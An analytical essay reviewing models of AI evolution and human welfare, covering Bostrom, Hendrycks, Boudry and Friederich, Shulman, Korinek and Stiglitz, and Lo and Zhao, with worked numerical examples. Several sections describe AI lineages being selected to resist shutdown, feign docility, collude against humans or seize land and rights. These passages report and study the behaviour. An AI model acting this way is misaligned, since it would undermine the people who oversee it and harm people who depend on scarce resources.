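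Bostrom argues that a single country could not keep this up. Rival powers that aimed only at economic output would outgrow it until it became marginal, disappeared or dropped the policy. It might foresee this and drop the policy early. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no outside competitors to outgrow it if it were less productive than it could be. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a shared, self-enforcing moral code. Bostrom warns that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

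Bostrom gives too little support for the step from "outgrown" to "disappeared". A country that falls behind loses land only if a neighbour can use its lead to conquer the land, buy it or secure a favourable law. An enclave might therefore survive without a power that steers evolution, provided its neighbours reliably stop one another from taking it. Bostrom could answer that such an arrangement, if permanent, is already a singleton, since his definition covers stable alliances and self-enforcing codes. That makes his claim more plausible, but it also means that the remedy could be much weaker than the phrase "world government" suggests.

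### Why selfish lineages might win

Bostrom is agnostic about whether evolution will take a bad turn by default. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks that by default it probably will, and he applies the argument to AI systems that companies and armies build. His reasoning has five steps:

1. AI systems will meet the conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition will be so strong that selection, more than the wishes of designers, determines which systems spread.
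3. Selection usually favours selfish variants.
4. The special circumstances in which animals evolve altruism will not make AI systems altruistic towards humans.
5. So the most influential AI systems will be selfish, and because they will also be more capable than people, they could take control of the future.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in a technical sense, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. An AI system that puts a worker out of a job may count as selfish even if it has no concept of a worker. A system that helps other AI systems but not humans also counts. This definition is so broad that the claim that selection favours selfishness is close to a truism. The substantive question is whether the traits that spread do so at the expense of humans.

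Hendrycks supports the claim about competition with the history of AI. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems taught themselves and performed much better, and developers accepted that they understood these systems less. He expects armies to accept worse trade-offs. Commanders who would otherwise be certain to lose a war may well give their AI systems more autonomy, even at a 10% risk of losing control of them.

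Hendrycks argues that selfish variants would win because they have more options. An agent told only not to get caught breaking the law may rarely break it, but gains an edge over a law-abiding rival each time it does. If that edge is 1% per generation, the unscrupulous lineage grows 2.7 times as large relative to its rival in a hundred generations, and about 21,000 times as large in a thousand. Selection would also favour systems that are hard to switch off, such as one that has become part of a power grid, because people will more often replace those that are easy to remove.

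Hendrycks then goes through the ways in which altruism and cooperation evolve and argues that each would fail to protect humans. Animals help those who can return the favour or spread a good reputation, but humans would have little to offer a far more capable AI system. People cooperate with other people and rarely with ravens. Animals also help their relatives. According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out, a gene for helping spreads if

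$$rB > C,$$

where $C$ is the cost to the helper, $B$ the benefit to the one it helps, and $r$ how closely the two are related. Between an AI system and a human, $r$ is practically zero. Groups whose members help each other can outcompete other groups, but a group of AI systems would gain nothing by including humans who slowed it down.

Hendrycks also does not want to rely on intelligent systems discovering morality. They might discover it and ignore it, as people often do, or they might adopt a moral theory that is bad for us. An AI system with the goal of maximizing total pleasure could conclude that humans use too much space and energy and that happier machines should replace them.

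This shows that selection would not reward AI systems for helping humans, but not that it would reward them for harming us. Ravens are doing well with almost no help from people, because people want little of what ravens need. Hendrycks mentions gorillas, which are at risk of extinction because their needs conflict with human goals, although hardly anyone wishes them harm. An enclave on land that nobody else could use would be in the ravens' position, but sunny fields are useful to machines as well.

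### Hendrycks's countermeasures

Hendrycks admits that none of his safeguards is reliable alone, so he proposes combining them. Developers can reward good behaviour in training, but systems learn to exploit badly chosen rewards. He tells the story of a dog in Paris in 1908 that was given a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and then began pushing children in. Developers can also inspect a system's inner workings, or add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks harmful actions. Selection might weaken these safeguards too, for instance by favouring systems that sincerely believe their harmful plans are harmless.

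Hendrycks's more ambitious idea is an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and humans against any system that tries to dominate the rest. He notes that such coalitions among humans have kept tyrants in check. A Leviathan works only as long as no single member is stronger than all the others combined, and it would be catastrophic if its AI members colluded against the humans. Hendrycks would therefore make AI systems depend on people, perhaps by programming them so that they can't function properly unless humans are well. He expects selection to favor systems without this dependence, because they would be more efficient.

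He concludes with three recommendations: support safety research, avoid giving AI systems rights for the next several decades, and get companies and countries to cooperate closely enough to remove the competition between them. If AI systems had no right to own land or vote, they couldn't outbid an enclave or change its laws in their own name. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, the farms began to disappear after robots had become legal persons. But firms owned by people can also outbid an enclave for land and lobby to change its laws, so withholding rights from AI systems would only partly protect it. The call for cooperation resembles Bostrom's singleton, except that it relies on agreement among existing powers.

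### Breeding for docility

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI systems may meet the minimal conditions for selection, but point out that dogs do too, and that breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing or not breeding the aggressive ones. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection, which covers deliberate breeding, to reach a conclusion that holds only for blind selection in the wild. Cocker spaniels are not dangerous, even if their genes can be described as manipulating people into breeding more of them.

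Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich say AI systems have so far been domesticated by this standard. OpenAI's GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects that a system that didn't do what people wanted would "soon die out". They add that domesticated systems can still be dangerous. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

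Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. In an appendix, he argues that people who compete don't choose freely. They select whatever keeps them in business, which he sees as little different from natural selection. Boudry and Friederich respond that competition can favour safety. Airlines compete for passengers partly on their safety record. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite some early critics' predictions.

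They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and engineers don't understand its inner workings well. But farmers bred crops for millennia without knowing about DNA, and they were still the ones selecting, even though some potato varieties turned out poisonous.

The aviation example is less encouraging for an enclave than for AI's customers. A crash kills the people who buy the tickets, so buyers have good reason to demand safe aircraft. When an AI-run firm takes over farmland, the people who suffer may never have bought anything from it. Markets protect bystanders badly, which is why factories polluted rivers until governments stopped them. A perfectly docile system will also help its owner get the enclave's land if the owner wants it. And if AI systems come to make most purchases themselves, as ems do in Hanson's economy, breeding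 for what buyers want will mainly serve the wants of AI systems rather than humans.

Some AI systems might pretend to be docile because they understand how people are selecting them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system must already have selfish aims to hide, so the pretence doesn't explain where those aims came from. Natural selection could produce the deception only if selfishness built up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no convincing reason to expect that. They don't claim to rule out dangerous deception that arises in some other way.

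Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks on one point. AI systems that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money could go feral, as animals do when they escape and breed on their own. After enough generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect these systems to seek dominance and to resist anyone who tried to switch them off. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. This would not necessarily protect an enclave, because such systems could still choose to become better at acquiring land.

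### Copies that act as one organism

Selection needs differences, so the accuracy of digital copying seems to pose another problem for Hendrycks's argument. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, explains how near-identical copies could form a superorganism, which he defines as a group of related emulations (ems, in Hanson's terms) whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, as a worker bee does for its hive.

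Carl Shulman's superorganisms would be very productive. An em could save its state when it is most alert, and the group could start a copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour or so. The group could also try thousands of teaching methods on thousands of copies, keep the most successful pupil as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. Ems that cared about their individual survival would refuse to work this way. In a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, the superorganisms could outbid them for the computers they need to exist.

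The same technique would keep goals constant. Copies normally diverge as they have different experiences, but a superorganism can test one saved state thoroughly and return its members to that state after a short period of work. Shulman suggests that a government could staff its whole police force this way. Two countries that distrusted each other could form joint inspection teams, with copies from both sides watching for treaty violations. Inspectors who were regularly returned to their saved states would also forget any secrets they had seen. The technique would make a singleton easier to create, whether a benevolent one or an unshakeable tyranny.

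Would such accurate copying remove the variation that selection needs? Within one lineage it could, but it leaves the differences between lineages untouched. If the acquisitive lineage in the earlier example, which doubles every year while its rival grows by half, makes up a fraction $p$ of the population, the Price equation gives its gain in one year as

$$\Delta p = \frac{0.5\,p(1-p)}{1.5 + 0.5\,p}.$$

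The gain shrinks from about seven percentage points at $p = 0.5$ to about one at $p = 0.95$, because there is hardly any variation left, and at $p = 1$ selection stops. With perfect copying, selection therefore continues until only one variant remains, and that result is permanent. If that variant respects the enclave, the enclave is safer than it could be among neighbours that can change, but if it doesn't, no later variant will appear that does.

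Selection would not produce this outcome if every lineage began with the aim of leaving the enclave alone and copied that aim exactly. There would be no variation in that aim for selection to act on, however much land the enclave held. Bostrom gives reasons to doubt that this would last. He agrees that error correction and checks before a copy runs could make random mutation negligible. But minds also change when they learn, acquire new abilities and combine modules from different sources, and nobody can foresee all the effects. He thinks a society could exclude such changes only by forbidding almost all experiment.

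Shulman's resets would undo much of the drift that comes from learning, but a superorganism that wants to use what its members learn has to take new snapshots, and each could contain a changed goal. When competition is intense, a lineage that refuses every risky improvement falls behind those that accept some. Shulman expects this pressure to force risky changes on everyone unless the lineages first agree to restrain themselves.

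The number of independent developers also matters. Suppose a thousand developers each launch a new lineage, and each independently has a 1% chance of leaving out the protective aim. The chance that all of them include it is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten developers, it is about 90%. These figures are invented, but they show that accurate copying would protect an enclave only if there were also control over who may create a lineage.

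### Who controls copying today

At present, people mostly have that control, although it is spread among a great many of them. Companies decide which models to train and release, customers decide which to pay for, and anyone with modest equipment can adapt a model whose weights are public. The family trees that Laufer and colleagues traced on Hugging Face record such choices.

A file can be copied exactly, whereas Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate for DNA copying of up to one per ten billion letters, even after the cell's repairs. Nearly all the differences between related models therefore come from deliberate changes, such as further training. Sibling models in those trees resemble each other closely, as one would expect if many people were adapting the same model to similar demands, which looks more like breeding than evolution in the wild.

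Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), think this could change soon. They call AI evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and they argue that such systems may emerge from current trends. Like Rana and Singh, they distinguish open ecosystems from settings in which humans act as breeders. The tests in which AI systems copied themselves without authorization don't show that these systems could pay for their own servers and keep multiplying outside a laboratory.

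According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and his co-authors suggest that a language model could work out which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find and incorporate code that provides them. Bacteria do something similar when they pick up genes for antibiotic resistance from unrelated bacteria. Boudry and Friederich expect such borrowing to weaken natural selection because it mixes lines of descent. That is true of competition between lineages, but a useful trait can spread faster when lineages copy it from one another. An effective way to get around land law, for example, could spread to lineages that had never sought land.

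As Open Forum reports, Müller and his co-authors accept that evolvable AI would be less likely to outcompete humans for resources if people kept a breeder's control over it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that they want this control to be centralized, "absolute and complete". That is very hard when millions of models are public, but complete control may not be necessary. A few stray copies that can't earn enough to keep running don't threaten anyone's farmland, while a lineage that a large company deliberately runs on a million servers could. Someone who wanted to protect an enclave should therefore watch the large users of land and power at least as closely as escaped copies.

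Eörs Szathmáry, one of the three, warns that the outcome could be a new major transition in evolution, in which AI replaces or at least dominates humans. He and John Maynard Smith introduced the term in 1995. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that they defined major transitions mainly as changes in how life stores and transmits information. After a transition, organisms that used to reproduce independently can also typically do so only as parts of a larger whole. The ancestors of our own cells, for example, probably formed when one microbe began living inside another. Critics objected that the original list mixed different kinds of event, since human language changed how information is transmitted but did not fuse people into a single organism. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* separates the two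 kinds for this reason.

On the stricter definition, machines that simply displaced people would not amount to a major transition, because no new individual would form. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) describes research exploring the possibility that humans and AI might grow so dependent on each other that they became a single evolutionary individual. That individual would benefit from looking after its human parts, as a cell benefits from maintaining its mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria. People in a separate enclave would not be among those parts, so they would have to rely on their neighbours' restraint with or without such a transition.

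### When taking the enclave pays

Suppose, then, that AI lineages do evolve, and that nobody controls them. Selection would still favour those that take the enclave's resources only if taking them makes a lineage grow faster than leaving them alone. Let $E$ be what the enclave holds and $W$ what a lineage holds. Taking the enclave pays, on average, if

$$\frac{E}{W} > c + qL,$$

where $c$ is the cost of taking it, $q$ the chance that others punish the taker, and $L$ the size of the penalty. The cost and the penalty are fractions of the lineage's holdings.

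If the enclave has 0.1% of the world's resources and a large lineage has 10%, taking the enclave's resources would increase the lineage's holdings by 1%. If the taking uses up 0.2% of the lineage's holdings and others punish half of all takers, a penalty of 1.6% of those holdings cancels the average gain, and a larger penalty makes restraint the more successful trait. This is Bostrom's idea of changing which traits selection favors, with a fine in place of a world government. It still requires someone able and willing to collect the fine.

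Smaller neighbours are harder to deter. A lineage the same size as the enclave would double its holdings by taking the enclave's. Even if others confiscated everything from half of the lineages that did this, the gamble would roughly break even on average, before costs. A lineage of that size might not be strong enough to seize the enclave's holdings, but it could try to get them by fraud. Penalties for theft also wouldn't discourage a buyer from offering a good price for them.

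The calculation treats the enclave as a separate target. However, a lineage can take a given enclave only once, whereas selection favours habits that bring repeated gains. Lineages that compete for land, power and computers every day would evolve general habits, such as bidding aggressively, exploiting gaps in the law or keeping agreements. They would probably apply those habits to the enclave too, even if its resources barely justified the effort of taking them. The enclave's prospects therefore depend largely on how AI lineages treat each other's property and on whether the rules they need among themselves also cover humans.

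## Korinek and Stiglitz's model of humans and machines competing for land and energy

Even if AI lineages never broke a property rule, humans who had to buy food or rent a home could still end up worse off, because they would compete with AIs for the same land and energy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) work out when this would happen. They assume that machines can do any human job and that people can build more machines cheaply. Under these assumptions, if the supply of land or another necessary input is fixed, wages fall, rents rise, and people who own nothing may not earn enough to live on.

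### Two populations and a fixed supply of land

Anton Korinek's slides *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018) give the model in its most general form. Humans and machines both supply labour, and both "absorb" goods, which is his word for using goods up to maintain themselves, improve and multiply. Economists usually separate the two, treating people as agents who consume and machines as equipment that firms buy. Korinek told the Darden School of Business that humans consume food and machines absorb electricity, "but the basic economic function is the same". A machine does not have to be conscious to absorb goods in this sense.

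Let $L$ be the size of a population, measured by the work it can do, and let $x$ be the goods that each unit of it absorbs. In the next period the population is

$$L' = G(x)\,L.$$

The growth function $G$ rises with absorption, $x$. If $G(x)$ is 1.1, the population grows by 10%, and if it is 0.9, the population shrinks by 10%. At some level of absorption, $G$ equals 1 and the population stays constant. That level is subsistence for humans and upkeep for machines. Malthus described human populations this way, and Korinek applies the same equation to machines.

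What the two populations absorb must add up to what the economy produces. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, writes this market-clearing condition as

$$X_h + X_m = Y = F(A_h L_h,\ A_m L_m,\ T).$$

Here $X_h$ and $X_m$ are the total amounts that humans and machines absorb, and whatever machines absorb is unavailable to humans. $Y$ is output, $A_h$ and $A_m$ measure how productive human and machine labour are, and $T$ is the fixed factor, such as land or energy.

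Lecture slides on the same subject, JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), class computers and robots as reproducible, and land, physical space, energy and raw materials as irreproducible. Labour has been in both groups. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* recounts that land was the bottleneck before industrialization, when a given area could feed only so many people. The workforce grew whenever there was food for more workers, so land was valuable and labour was not. In the industrial age, people could add machinery much faster than the workforce could grow, and labour became more valuable. Machines that can do human work would make labour easy to reproduce again.

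That alone need not hurt anyone. In a version of the model without land, Korinek and Stiglitz find that investors respond to abundant labour by building more of everything that labour needs. The economy then grows exponentially, and human wages may end up where they started. But if production needs a factor that nobody can reproduce, such as land, its scarcity eventually limits growth. Human real wages fall, and the owners of the scarce factor absorb all the rents. Korinek and Stiglitz call this result the "Return of Scarcity".

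### A worked example

Suppose that output is

$$Y = 10\sqrt{L\,T},$$

where $L$ is human and machine labour added together and land $T$ is fixed at 1. This is a simple case of the production function in Korinek's slides. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more unit of labour adds to output, which is $5/\sqrt{L}$. Wages then take half of output, and the other half goes to landowners as rent. Machines own no land in this example, and someone builds another machine whenever the wage is higher than its upkeep.

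If a machine's upkeep is 1, people stop building machines when there are 25 units of labour. Output is then 50, rent is 25 and the wage is 1. If better hardware cuts upkeep to 0.5, each machine earns twice its upkeep, so people build more, and each new machine lowers the wage a little. Building stops again when labour reaches 100 and the wage has fallen to 0.5, by which point output and rent have both doubled.

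A human who needs 0.8 to live could live on the old wage but not on the new one. The wage drops below 0.8 once there are about 39 units of labour, well before the expansion ends. A worker who owns 2% of the land still receives 1.5 in total, because her rent has risen by 0.5 and her wage has fallen by the same amount. Anyone who owns a larger share gains.

| Machine upkeep and wage | Labour | Output | Rent | Income of worker with 2% of land | Income of worker with 0.1% of land |
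|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 500 | 250 | 5.1 | 0.35 |
| 0.02 | 62,500 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 25.02 | 1.27 |

The worker with 0.1% of the land would be comfortable under the conditions in the last row, but she would starve before they arrived. Someone who owns a share $a$ of the land has an income of $s + 25a/s$ when upkeep is $s$. As upkeep falls, this income drops to a minimum of $10\sqrt{a}$ and then rises. To stay above 0.8 throughout, a worker needs at least 0.64% of the land. An enclave with smaller holdings per person would need savings, or some way to borrow against future rents, to get through the middle of the transition.

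Wages fall in Korinek and Stiglitz's model even though machines add to total output. The income from an extra machine equals what it adds to output, but the machine also shifts income from existing workers to the owners of whatever is used alongside labour. At the margin, the owners gain exactly what the workers lose. In the example, when a 26th unit of labour is added, the first 25 together lose about half a unit of income, and landowners gain about as much without doing anything to earn it.

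### Ownership decides who survives

In the example, ten humans who together own all the land gain when machine upkeep falls. If upkeep drops from 1 to 0.5, each human's wages fall from 1 to 0.5 but their rent rises from 2.5 to 5, so their total income rises from 3.5 to 5.5. Korinek uses the term "human maximum" for an arrangement in which humans collect all the rent and machines get only their upkeep. He suggests that we could think of the machines either as human property or as "emancipated but broke".

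If machines own the land instead, they can spend the rent on running more machines. With upkeep at 0.5 and no humans left, labour would grow to 400 units, at which point upkeep would use up the whole output of 200. The wage would then be only 0.25, and rent would cover the other half of each machine's upkeep. A few landless humans would earn about half of what they earned when humans owned the land. People who never had any land are therefore worse off if other humans lose theirs.

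In the model, then, the survival of humans depends on whether they own enough of the fixed factor, however hard they work. Korinek states this as a proposition. If machines become ever more productive, the value of human labour and the number of humans both fall towards zero, unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. Humans stay at the human maximum, and machines have no property rights of their own.
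2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into human consumption goods.
3. Machines can't do without some good that only human labour can help to produce.

An enclave might be able to rely on the first condition if it held enough land and could keep it. The second seems unlikely as long as machines have a use for sunlight. The third fails if machines can do every human job, as Korinek and Stiglitz assume.

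The human population in Korinek's model also grows until it has used up any surplus, so even at its maximum size, people live at subsistence. A human enclave, by definition, holds its population roughly constant, so the ten landowners would keep the 5.5 each or spend it on something other than more people.

### How the squeeze would feel

Korinek and Stiglitz expect humans to benefit in the early stages. Most of the scarce inputs that machines need at first, such as silicon, matter little to humans, and humans gain from trading with such productive machines. Later the machines' demand spreads to land and energy. Land and energy prices rise until ordinary people have to cut back, and eventually the human population declines. This could happen without famine if more and more people decided that they couldn't afford children because of the price of space and education.

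The example has only one good, so human and machine needs always cost the same. In reality, a human needs some land directly, for food and a place to live. If each person needs 1% of the land, renting it costs 0.25 when machine upkeep is 1, and 2.5 when upkeep is 0.1 and the wage is also 0.1. Korinek and Stiglitz make the same point about housing. Even if workers could still buy as many manufactured goods as before, richer people might outbid them for homes near the centre of a city and leave them with a long commute.

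Korinek adds that the goods machines use become cheaper faster than the goods humans consume, because human consumption depends more on human labour. The economy would be growing fast, measured in machine goods, while some people could afford less food and housing. A pension that rose with an average price index could therefore fall behind the prices of what pensioners buy. An enclave that grew its own food would be affected only through what it bought from outside.

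### Work that only humans can do

Economists' standard reply to the fear that machines will make people useless is the principle of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as when a rich country trades with a poor one. In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, Korinek accepts this but says that the principle does not predict terms good enough to live on. In the example, the landless worker can always find a job that pays 0.5, and both she and her employer gain from it, but she needs 0.8 to live.

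Experience so far supports the optimists. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, acknowledges that average wages have risen through two centuries of automation, but argues that AI able to replace human workers could break the pattern. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, conclude that under plausible assumptions new technology is unlikely to lower the wages of all workers, and that average wages rise if investment goods become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Wages also do not fall in the version of Korinek and Stiglitz's model without land. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the inputs that work with labour can keep expanding. The usual assumption is that doubling all labour and capital doubles output. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* notes that output could rise somewhat less than that, because land and other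 natural resources would not have doubled, or somewhat more. In the worked example, doubling labour on the same land raises output by only 41%.

Humans would fare much better if automation stayed incomplete. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work left for humans, and wages may rise forever. Suppose that tasks only humans could do earned 5% of all output. Ten humans would share 5 when output was 100 and 125 when it was 2,500, without owning any land. But this income would last only until machines could do those tasks, and anyone who had to pay the 125 would have a strong reason to automate them.

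### More land and more energy

People and machines might also increase the supply of the fixed factor. Korinek and Stiglitz mention that a sufficiently capable AI could work on each resource limit in turn, much as people have so far avoided the limits that fossil fuels seemed to impose. They put human energy use at about 0.1% of what Earth receives from the sun. The share looks closer to 0.01%, since the world uses about 20 terawatts and receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. On either figure, energy use could double at least nine more times before it matched the sunlight Earth receives.

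Surprisingly, a larger supply does little for landless workers in the long run. With any amount of land $T$ and upkeep $s$, the example settles at

$$L = \frac{25\,T}{s^2}.$$

If the supply of land quadrupled overnight when upkeep was 0.5, the wage would jump from 0.5 to 1. Machines would then multiply from 100 to 400, returning the wage to 0.5 and rent per unit of land to 50. New land therefore keeps the wage higher only while its supply grows faster than machines can multiply. That could be a long time if machines were slow to build, but machines whose software can be copied for almost nothing need only hardware and power to catch up.

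Better use of existing land works in much the same way. If land limits growth and machines and equipment are poor substitutes for it, Korinek and Stiglitz expect technological progress to eventually concentrate on making land more productive, and the economy to grow only as fast as that progress allows. Each field would then earn more for its owner, and a tenant would pay more rent for it.

### Taxing rent

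Korinek and Stiglitz's main remedy is for the government to tax land rents and share out the money. The fixed supply of land causes the problem, because nobody can make more when rents rise, but it also means that taxing rents doesn't reduce the supply. They conclude that technology that replaces workers can leave everyone better off as long as the government can tax and redistribute these rents.

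In the example with upkeep at 0.5, each landless human is 0.3 short of subsistence. Ten such people need 3 in total, which a 6% tax on the rent of 50 would raise. Output would stay at 100, because the land would still be there and machines would still earn their upkeep. A 20% tax on the machines' wages would reduce output to 80, because builders would stop adding machines once the pre-tax wage fell to 0.625, leaving only 64 units of labour.

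Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, reach the same conclusion for a model economy in which labour no longer matters. They suggest that the list of fixed factors could grow to include radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and some unique datasets. In practice, it is hard to tell which factors are truly fixed. Known rare earth deposits are limited, for instance, but a heavy tax on them might discourage people from looking for more. A tax on all rents would also fall on the enclave's own land.

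Other economists disagree about where the scarcity will be. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect computers and robots to be the bottleneck, and the share of income going to their owners to rise towards 100%. They therefore want governments to spread ownership of this capital, or to tax it and pay out the proceeds. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which gives advice for the United Kingdom, attributes the lasting surplus to intellectual property in AI. Firms send this surplus abroad as licence fees, which they deduct from their taxable profits, so ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing.

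An enclave that owned plenty of farmland but no shares or patents would earn much less in either of these economies than in Korinek and Stiglitz's. It would also be safer from rising prices, because its neighbours would be short of chips or licences and would have less reason to bid for its land. This protection may only be temporary, since factories can make more chips and robots until they run short of sites, power or materials.

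### Enforcing the claim

Taxing rent requires a government that can still collect the tax. Korinek and Stiglitz question whether governments could, mostly in footnotes, but the doubt affects their whole remedy. They point out that the people who set and enforced property rights have not always been the most intelligent. If AI systems were only somewhat cleverer than humans, humans could still threaten to switch off their computers, but if the gap became very large, humans might be like a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults. Korinek lists brute force and using superior intelligence to extract rents among the ways machines could gain resources outside the market, and gives computer viruses as an existing example.

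Korinek and Lockwood consider a case in which an AI entity already owns all the capital. It spends part of output on its own goals, which do nothing for humans and which the government can't tax. The government takes a share $\tau$ of the rest, so that capital in the next year is

$$K' = (1-\tau)(A-d)K,$$

where $A$ is gross output per unit of capital, including the capital itself, and $d$ is what the entity spends on its own goals. They compare the decision to harvesting a growing tree. In the simplest version, the best rate equals the rate at which humans discount the future, commonly about 4% a year. If 100 units of capital became 120 after the entity's own spending, humans would receive 4.8 in the first year. Leaving the other 115.2 to grow would bring them about 20 a year after a decade. With a different assumption about how willing people are to wait, the best rate for the same economy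 is about 11%.

This calculation leaves out land, so the tree can grow forever. With a fixed factor such as land, growth would slow and the harvest would stop rising. In this model, the entity also pays the tax every year, although it owns all the capital. A government would then depend on the entity's willingness to pay, as the retired humans do in Moravec's scenario.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a second remedy, which they call a human "reservation". Humans start out with some land and other scarce resources. If the law stopped them from transferring these, they could keep using them whatever happened to prices. Energy gets used up, so humans would need permanent rights to a continuing supply. A government could instead pay humans an income, adjusted regularly to the prices of these resources.

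The ban on selling exists because both sides would often want the sale. Korinek and Stiglitz think AI systems may be more patient than humans and may also earn more from the same land. The worker who owns 2% of the land receives a rent of 1 a year. If she discounts the future at 5%, that income is worth 20 to her, while a machine that discounts it at 2% values it at 50. At a price of 30, both believe they have gained, and the worker can live very well for several years. Once she or her children have spent the money, the family has only a wage of 0.5.

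A reservation seems easier to maintain than a tax, because its neighbours only have to stay out, whereas a tax requires them to hand something over every year. But a reservation protects only those who already have land. Korinek and Stiglitz add in a final footnote that all of this assumes superintelligent AI systems don't use their powers to cancel the property rights.

### Machines as customers

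Like Hanson, Korinek thinks an economy can run without human customers, and he calls the opposite belief a fallacy. His model has a steady state with no humans.

The model may apply even though present machines don't buy things for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood note that the same thing could happen if a few people owned the AI industry, already consumed as much as they wanted, and reinvested nearly everything else. Growiec and colleagues similarly compare autonomous AI to foreign owners, since profits going to either have the same effect on the distribution of income within a country. AI systems could also divert resources from their owners. *Some Simple Economics of AGI (2026)* describes a "parasitic" regime in which AI agents use up capital and computing power on measurable targets that don't benefit people, and consume more than they produce. An enclave could therefore face rising prices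 before any AI system could legally own land.

In 2018, Korinek thought a few trends already fit his model: rising prices for programmers and for land in Silicon Valley, labour's falling share of income, and the growing wealth of technology firms. He treats such firms as early examples of artificial agents because they absorb large amounts of resources to maintain and improve themselves. The Darden School of Business reports that these firms spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. Demand for hardware has grown quickly since then. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the cumulative computing power used to train and run leading AI models doubles every six months, though they find AI's wider economic effects disappointing so far.

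None of this is strong evidence for the model. Land in Silicon Valley could have become expensive because well-paid people wanted to live there. Computing can also grow faster than its use of electricity and land, since newer chips do more with the same power. And people still buy the services that data centres provide and own shares in the companies, so when a data centre outbids other users for electricity, part of the benefit comes back to people as services and dividends. A household that uses few of those services and owns no shares would get little back. If the data centre's demand also raised the household's electricity bill, it would be in much the same position as the landless worker.

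## Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI evolving together

The machines in Korinek and Stiglitz's model compete with humans for land and energy but don't need humans. Today's AI systems do need people to build and repair data centres and decide which models to run. The writer Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat humans kindly because they would depend on us. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering examine his idea mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, a draft of November 2026. They find that selection can favour AI lineages that help humans even when helping slows those lineages' growth, but the amount of help it favours may be too small to keep humans alive.

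### Helping as insurance

In the model, an AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. In each cycle of training and deployment, an instance either puts everything it earns into running more copies, which Lo and Zhao call self-directed action, or gives up a fraction $c$ of its earnings to provide a service to humans, such as public-health work. All instances in a lineage inherit the same probability $f$ of helping, so in a large lineage a share $f$ of them help in any cycle. The model doesn't require the AI systems to understand or care about any of this.

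In each cycle, there is a probability $p$ of a failure that hits the whole lineage at once, because its instances share weights and infrastructure. Animals also face shared risks, and *Group Selection as Behavioral Adaptation to Systematic Risk* gives weather, food and predators as examples. After a failure, a lineage that cannot repair itself keeps only the instances that humans restore. Humans restore a helpful instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$, so $s$ measures how accurately they select helpful instances.

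In this example, a lineage cannot repair itself, humans never restore the wrong instance, helping has a 10% cost, and the chance of failure is 2% per cycle. This gives an average of one failure in fifty cycles. The table shows what happens if the failure comes in the fiftieth cycle and each restored instance continues as a single instance. Sizes are percentages of the size a lineage that never helps has reached just before the failure.

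| Share of instances that help | Size before the failure | Size after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 |
| 10% | 61 | 6.1 |
| 20% | 37 | 7.4 |
| 40% | 14 | 5.4 |
| 100% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lineage that never helps is the largest for 49 cycles and then disappears. The one that always helps loses nothing in the failure, but by then it has fallen far behind. A lineage does best if a fifth of its instances help, much as a household does best if it spends some, but not all, of its income on insurance.

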